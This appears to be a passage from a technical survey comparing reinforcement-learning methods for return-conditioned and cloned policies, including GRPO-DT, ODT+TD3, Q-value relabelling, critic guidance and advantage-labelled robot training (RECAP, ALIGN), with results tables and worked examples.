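Scoring each action by its immediate reward failed on every task, which agrees with Luo and Zhu's finding that a score has to include rewards far in the future. Resets are evidently not essential, but PPO, which does train a critic, had a higher average on all three robots. The data budgets were also at least 400 times what ODT had for its online phase. With that much data, differences between states can average out, so a group of actions from different states can give a usable baseline, whereas Luo and Zhu's small groups needed a common starting point.

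Continuous actions may also cause problems. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026), a small motion controller exposed to wind learned with GRPO only when it had to choose from a fixed set of actions. It then succeeded in 98.6 per cent of trials after 64 training steps and in all of them after 256. But GRPO-DT succeeded with continuous actions on three locomotion robots and three hand tasks, so discrete actions are not a prerequisite in general. A more useful warning from the paper is that a conventional feedback controller, after simple tuning, also succeeded in every trial and moved more smoothly than the 256-step policy.

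Work on the supervised version has also continued. *OnDeFog* (2026) builds on ODT, including its relabelling, for settings where observations sometimes fail to arrive. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (2025) combines value functions with sequence modelling in one method for offline and online use.

### Starting from plain cloning

If the return token adds little online, one can clone the data without return labels and improve the clone with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) does this without a pre-collected dataset. A small feedforward policy first learns the task with TD3 while a transformer clones its actions. The transformer, which never receives a return, then takes over as the actor and continues with TD3, keeping the critics trained with the small policy. On image-based tasks this cut training time by up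 to half, and the replay buffer could be as small as 10,000 to 20,000 steps.

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared critics trained on logged data before online training with critics that started from random weights. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, starting from identical cloned policies, pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit and hurt performance on several tasks. Where it sped up early learning, the advantage later disappeared.

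Their explanation is that a critic trained on logged data learns the value of actions under the cloned policy, but online training needs their value under the improved policy. They tested this with a base policy that already succeeded almost every time. Its critic still ranked actions differently from the critic of a policy trained online to 100 per cent success. Three ways of maximising value offline did not close the gap.

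More varied experience did help. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same data, ran them all and put the resulting episodes in the replay buffer before online training. The policies choose slightly different actions in the same state, which gives the critic actions to compare. Performance averaged 1.26 times that of only pretraining the critic.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion on eight groups of sparse-reward tasks with five runs each. They trained the policy by behavioural cloning, then warmed up a new critic on the logged data for only 0.5 per cent of the total training steps. Across four algorithms, this matched or beat carrying over a critic from offline training. The largest gain came on a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons, where one algorithm's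 success rate was about 70 per cent instead of less than 40. Letting the new critic guide the policy from the start of the warm-up generally improved the results, although they had expected it to mislead the policy.

ODT+TD3 trains its critics during the offline phase, so adding it to an existing Decision Transformer requires redoing the pretraining. If offline critics contribute as little as these findings suggest, one could instead add new critics to any pretrained Decision Transformer after a short warm-up. The evidence comes from other kinds of policy, so this needs testing on the task at hand.

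Cloning a policy and then improving it with a critic can also work with few online steps. In *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows*, Ha, Lee and Park (2026) train a cloned policy to propose several actions, let a critic pick the best and use a second network to adjust it. A penalty keeps the adjustment small, so the final action stays near something the behaviour policy might have done. On 50 OGBench tasks, the method succeeded 91 per cent of the time after 500,000 online steps, the same number that Yan and colleagues gave ODT. The two papers used different tasks, however, and none of these papers compares a cloning-based method with ODT+TD3 or GRPO-DT on equal terms.

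### Choosing by budget

GRPO-DT is the strongest candidate if the simulator is fast and can restore saved states, particularly when the logged data is poor. PPO-DT is worth trying first because it needs far fewer steps per round and no resets, and it did about as well on random locomotion data. It failed on the hand and maze tasks, but those failures are obvious early. If the return input is no longer needed, ordinary PPO is also worth comparing, since it did well against GR2PO.

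When each step is expensive, slow or wears down a machine, methods that replay old experience are the sensible choice. ODT+TD3 suits a builder who already has a return-conditioned policy and wants to keep some control over its level of performance. Otherwise, a cloned policy with a fresh critic is simpler. The supervised or cloning term should stay in the loss on tasks with many action dimensions, since TD3 alone often collapsed on the simulated hand. The critic variant of GRPO-DT also avoids resets, but one dataset is weak evidence for using it on real equipment.

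When rewards are sparse, a critic works better than comparing short attempts, because if none of the eight attempts from a state reaches the goal, they all score zero and the comparison doesn't show how to improve. GRPO-DT did well on the smallest maze partly because its 200 evaluation steps could reach the goal from many reset points. ODT+TD3 scored slightly higher there with far less interaction. For robot-arm tasks that reward only completion, the closest evidence is the cloning results of Li and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues. ODT+TD3 failed completely on large mazes, and more online steps are unlikely to help until some episodes reach the goal. The builder should first collect successful demonstrations or switch to a method that can stitch trajectories together.

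## Labelling data with a learned critic and keeping the policy supervised

A critic can improve a policy without sending it any gradient. The critic learns to estimate value and labels the recorded steps, and the policy is fitted to the labelled data by likelihood, as in ordinary RCSL. Kumar and colleagues' stronger variant of 2019, which conditioned on the advantage, already worked this way.

### What a value label adds to a return

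Suppose the warehouse robot's log has 400 episodes, 300 starting at the dock and 100 in the aisle. In 100 of the dock episodes, the robot takes the parcel for a reward of 2. In another 100, it opens an unmarked box, which gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. In the remaining 100, it drives to the aisle for a reward of −1 and turns back. In the episodes that start in the aisle, it loads the crate for a reward of 5.

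| Action at the dock | Return label | Value label |
|---|---|---|
| Take the parcel | 2 | 2 |
| Open the box | 10 in ten episodes, 0 in ninety | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Drive to the aisle | −1 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

A policy trained on the return labels and given a target return of 10 always opens the box, which earns 1 on average. Even with the best target, it earns only 2. A policy trained on the value labels and given a target of 4 drives to the aisle, where its remaining target is 5, and loads the crate, for a return of 4.

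The value labels differ from the returns in two ways. Averaging over all the episodes that opened the box removes the effect of luck, and the maximum in the Bellman update carries the crate's value from one set of episodes to another. A critic that only averaged recorded returns would remove the effect of luck but would not carry over the crate's value, so it would label the drive −1.

### Relabelling returns with Q-values

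Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, train a critic with CQL, replace some of the returns-to-go, and then train an ordinary Decision Transformer. Their program works backwards through each trajectory and sets

R(t−1) = r(t−1) + max(R(t), V(s(t)))

where V is the critic's value for the state. This resembles the relabelling rule of Liu and colleagues, with a learned value in place of the best label in the log. Because CQL deliberately underestimates values, a value above the recorded return is probably credible, and the program uses it. Otherwise it keeps the recorded return.

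The rule gives the drive to the aisle its correct label of 4, but it leaves the lucky boxes at 10 because taking a maximum can raise a label but never lower it. The method therefore helps with stitching but does little to correct for lucky outcomes.

On three mazes that reward only reaching the goal, the average score was 13.8 for DT, 33.9 for the relabelled version (QDT) and 62.0 for CQL itself. QDT trailed CQL partly because CQL's values were discounted and the returns were not, so the values were too small by comparison and the program used them too rarely. When Yamagata and colleagues discounted the labels as well, QDT's average rose to 64.5, although the largest maze needed a different discount factor from the other two.

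The critic's errors also affected the policy. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, with all the reward moved to the last step, the CQL critic overestimated the value of most states. QDT scored 29.6, while plain DT scored 51.6. Making CQL much more conservative raised QDT's score to 46.9, still below DT's.

### Critic guidance

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the recorded returns as labels and changes the loss. Its critic learns from complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping, to predict the mean and spread of the return after each action. The policy's loss is the usual squared error against the recorded action plus a penalty when the critic's expected return for the predicted action differs from the requested return. The penalty's gradient passes through the critic into the policy, so this method sits between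 pure labelling and ODT+TD3.

They tested it on a two-armed gambling task that matches the one-state example of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which the behaviour policy rarely picks the better arm. DT and top-% cloning learned poor behaviour, while the critic-guided version came close to the best possible result. On nine locomotion datasets it averaged 82.4, against 77.7 for their own DT runs, and more than two-thirds of that gain came from Hopper's medium data. Its achieved returns also followed the requested ones more closely than DT's did.

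### Why "better than average" is enough

The label can be much simpler than a return. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) label each recorded action as better or worse than the behaviour policy's average in that state, train the policy with the label as an input, and set the label to "better" when they run the policy.

In the belt-and-lift log, the behaviour policy averaged a return of 3.40. The lift has an advantage of 2.60 and the belt −0.65, so every lift episode is labelled "better", including the 40 that returned 0. A policy asked for "better" always takes the lift and averages 6, whereas the policy asked for a return of 10 averaged 4.92.

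The general argument takes two steps. With the advantage A(s,a) measured against the behaviour policy β, conditioning on "better" gives

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · 1(A(s,a) ≥ 0) / P(better|s)

This policy keeps β's relative preferences among the better actions and drops the others. All the actions it takes have an advantage of at least zero, so taking one such action and then following β earns at least as much as following β throughout. The same holds in the next state, and the one after that, which gives a chain:

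V_β(s) ≤ E_π[r₁ + V_β(s₂)] ≤ E_π[r₁ + r₂ + V_β(s₃)] ≤ … ≤ V_π(s)

The new policy is therefore at least as good as β from every state. Frans and colleagues prove this for any weight on the actions that is bounded, nonnegative and never decreases as the advantage rises. Such a weight can't be negatively correlated with the advantage in any state, and β's average advantage is zero, so reweighting can't make the average negative.

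Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't need a nearly deterministic environment or a target that enough trajectories reached. Some action is always at least as good as the average, so the condition "better" always has support in the data. But the proof assumes exact advantages, a fully observed state and a policy that reproduces the formula exactly, and it guarantees only one step of improvement. If the log contained a third route averaging 3.5, that route would also count as "better", and the policy would choose between it and the lift in proportion to how often each appeared in the log.

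### Setting the strength at run time

*Guidance* exaggerates the effect of the label. With a weight w, the policy becomes

π_w(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · (π(a|s, label) / β(a|s))^w

At w = 0 this is plain cloning, and at w = 1 it is the conditioned policy. In the belt-and-lift log, conditioning on a return label of 10 raised the lift's probability from 20 to 67 per cent. With the same label, the probability is 94 per cent at w = 2 and 99 per cent at w = 3.

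Frans and colleagues apply this to *flow* policies, a relative of diffusion models, which build an action from random noise in a series of small moves. They blank out the label in 10 per cent of the training examples, so that one network learns both the cloned and the conditioned policy. When the policy runs, each move is

v = (1 − w) · v(no label) + w · v(better)

The user can thus change w without retraining. In theory, changing w should make no difference with an exact better-or-worse label, because the ratio in the formula is then the same for all the better actions. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but report that larger weights improved performance up to a point, beyond which it sometimes fell. The theorem does not cover this gain, which presumably comes from imperfections in the network.

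They compared ways of turning one critic, trained with IQL, into a policy. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with the same exponential weights as AWAC. Flow Q-learning (FQL) and DDPG update the policy along the critic's gradient, with a penalty for moving away from the data.

| Average success rate (%) | AWR, diffusion policy | FQL | DDPG | Better-or-worse label with guidance |
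|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine OGBench tasks | 27.8 | 27.1 | 2.4 | 36.8 |
| Eight Robomimic tasks | 45.6 | 38.0 | not tested | 56.3 |

The label scored highest on average, but not on every task. On one maze FQL reached 98.3 and the label 75.0, with a standard deviation of 43 points over four runs. Frans and colleagues tuned one setting of each method on every task. Tuning guidance takes a single training run, but choosing w still requires trial runs in the environment.

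Guidance can also work without a critic. When the policy was conditioned on a goal, guidance with a fixed weight of 3 outperformed the ordinary goal-conditioned policy on 17 of 24 tasks and did worse on three. All of these tests used simulators.

### RECAP on real robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used the better-or-worse label to train robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP in *π*0.6*. Its policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements.

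The reward is −1 for every step until the episode ends, with a large extra penalty if a person judges the result a failure. The return of a successful episode is therefore the negative of the number of steps it took, and the critic learns to predict from the current images how many steps remain. It learns from complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues say a Q-learning critic could in principle do better, but they found theirs simple and highly reliable.

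For each recorded step the program then computes

A = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(state 50 steps later) − V(current state)

Fifty steps are one second of movement. If the advantage A exceeds a threshold, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". With this threshold, about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts are usually labelled positive. When a person takes over the controls to correct a mistake, the correction is always labelled positive. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with its ordinary imitation loss.

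This label passes information between trajectories, because V(state 50 steps later) reflects every episode that went through similar states, but it removes only part of the effect of luck. Applied to the log with the unmarked box and a lookahead of one step, the critic would value the dock at 0.67 and the aisle at 2.5. The drive would score −1 + 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.83, the parcel 1.33, the ten winning boxes 9.33 and the ninety empty ones −0.67. With a threshold of zero, a policy conditioned on "positive" would open the box 5 per cent of the time, down from 33 per cent in the log. With a threshold of 5, only the winning boxes would be labelled positive, and the policy would open the box every time. The improvement argument holds under noisy labels only if better actions are at least as likely as worse ones to get a positive label, and a strict threshold can break that condition when outcomes within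 the lookahead depend on chance.

The policy is pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then trained on demonstrations of the task itself. The robots then attempt the task, and each round retrains the critic and the policy on all the data collected so far, starting again from the pretrained networks. Amin and colleagues found this restart useful for avoiding drift.

| Task | Data collected on the robots | Rounds | Result |
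|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 unaided attempts per round | 2 | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | not stated | Throughput more than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | 1 | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 unaided, 360 with corrections per round | 2 | Throughput doubled, success about 90% |

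*Throughput* is the number of successful completions per hour, and the baseline is the same model after training on the demonstrations alone. The failure rate roughly halved on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

In another test, Amin and colleagues tried to remove one fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. They credit this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment, so the corrections may have contributed. The T-shirts-and-shorts task is better evidence that reinforcement learning works without corrections, since it used only unaided attempts.

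### Whether the gains continue

None of these experiments ran more than two rounds. On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90 per cent and the second mainly made the robot faster. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so the method would have seemed to fail if training had stopped after one round. *SOP* (2026) also ran RECAP for two rounds, on several tasks with one policy, and reports an improvement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a single round of it as a baseline for a fleet of 96 robots. More rounds might improve the policy further, or the gains might level off, as they did with ODT.

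There is reason to expect a critic's labels to work better than ODT. In the one-state task where ODT stayed near −0.95, a critic would label actions slightly to the right as better than average and those to the left as worse. If the noise is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, the better half of the actions averages 0.005 further right, so a policy refitted on that half moves 0.005 per round. It would need about 190 rounds to reach the peak at 0, compared with 29 for the critic's gradient under similar assumptions, because the amount of variation in the data limits each step.

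### Labels against gradients on the same robot data

Amin and colleagues also trained policies with AWR and with a variant of PPO on the data RECAP had collected for T-shirts and shorts. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slow policies. The PPO variant trained stably only with a tight limit on how far each update could move the policy, and it did not perform well.

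They point out that the two baselines had a slight advantage, because their training data was better than what they would have collected themselves. PPO had a larger disadvantage, because it had to learn from a fixed batch of data from other policies. The experiment shows that the label makes better use of a fixed batch of robot data. It did not test PPO with a simulator and unlimited attempts, where Luo and Zhu's results were strong.

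There are few independent comparisons. *RePO-VLA* (2026) tested RECAP's labelling step without its online loop and concluded that neither its own method nor RECAP was consistently better. It used an outside reproduction of RECAP because the official code was not available. *CFG-Policy* (2026) combines the two approaches by using guidance to mix an exploring policy with an exploiting one and training one of them with reinforcement learning.

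### What the label needs in order to work

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how the label can lose its effect when the critic assigns it wrongly or the policy ignores it. They built their dataset by mixing 100 clean demonstrations with 100 that contained failed attempts and recoveries.

To assign labels, they replaced the value estimate with a classifier that takes two frames and predicts whether the later one is clearly further along in the task. They trained it on the time order of frames in 400 clean demonstrations. To make the policy use the label, they fed it into every layer of the part that generates actions, where it rescales and shifts the activations. Decoupled DT uses the return in much the same way.

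| Success rate over 30 trials (%) | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, clean demonstrations only | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Cloning, all demonstrations | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| RECAP-style labels, given as text | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Classifier's labels, given as text | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Classifier's labels, fed into the action layers (ALIGN) | 90.0 | 56.7 |

Each step seems to help, but with only 30 trials the estimates are uncertain. On the key task, ALIGN succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 39 to 73 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish separate contributions from the better labels and the better way of feeding them in. They also trained each policy only once on a fixed dataset, so their results do not show whether gains would continue over further rounds.

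On a third task, opening a wardrobe door, they added a baseline that most papers leave out. They deleted the frames that the same classifier marked as negative, only 5.7 per cent of the data, and trained a policy on the rest by behaviour cloning.

| Method | Success over 50 trials (%) | Average time when successful (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all demonstrations | 34 | 51.7 |
| RECAP-style labels, fed into the action layers | 64 | 42.5 |
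| Cloning after deleting negative frames | 76 | 50.5 |
| ALIGN | 86 | 43.2 |

Filtering accounts for 42 of the 52 points that ALIGN gained over cloning. The other ten points are five trials in fifty, which could be chance, but the labelled policies were also seven or eight seconds faster. The large effect of filtering repeats the pattern of return-conditioning and top-% cloning, where selecting good data explained most of the score.

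### What labelling gives up

A wrong label teaches the policy the wrong behaviour. ALIGN's classifier, the most accurate of those tested, marked 21 per cent of the useful frames in the bowl task as negative. The classifier measures progress through the task, which is only a stand-in for advantage. A careful pause before a difficult grasp makes no visible progress but may be the right thing to do. RECAP's critic avoids bootstrapping, but it estimates the value of the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, so it would put the aisle at 2.5, although a robot that always loaded the crate would earn 5 there.

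As in ordinary RCSL, the policy also can't choose an action that is missing from the data, however the data are labelled. New behaviour therefore has to come from randomness in the policy or from people. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as largely greedy. It relies on human corrections to find new solutions, and people must also judge each attempt and reset the scene. A high guidance weight w does not solve this, because it pushes actions to the edge of what the network has learned. Amin and colleagues found that it could make the robot's movements too aggressive, and they kept w between 1.5 and 2.5 when they used guidance at all.

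The safety limit from return-conditioning also weakens, as it does for Reinformer and R²CSL, because a policy conditioned on the label "positive" selects again in every state. If 40 per cent of the actions in each state count as positive, a harm that needs ten particular choices in a row can become about 9,500 times as likely as in the data.

A builder can test the labels with little effort before committing to the full method. The first test is to compare the critic's labels with a few hundred frames marked by hand. The second is to delete the negative frames and clone the rest, as in the wardrobe experiment, because this may deliver most of the gain. The third is to switch the label between positive and negative in the same state and check that the predicted action changes. If it doesn't, the network isn't using the label, and feeding the label in closer to the output is a better next step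 than collecting more data.
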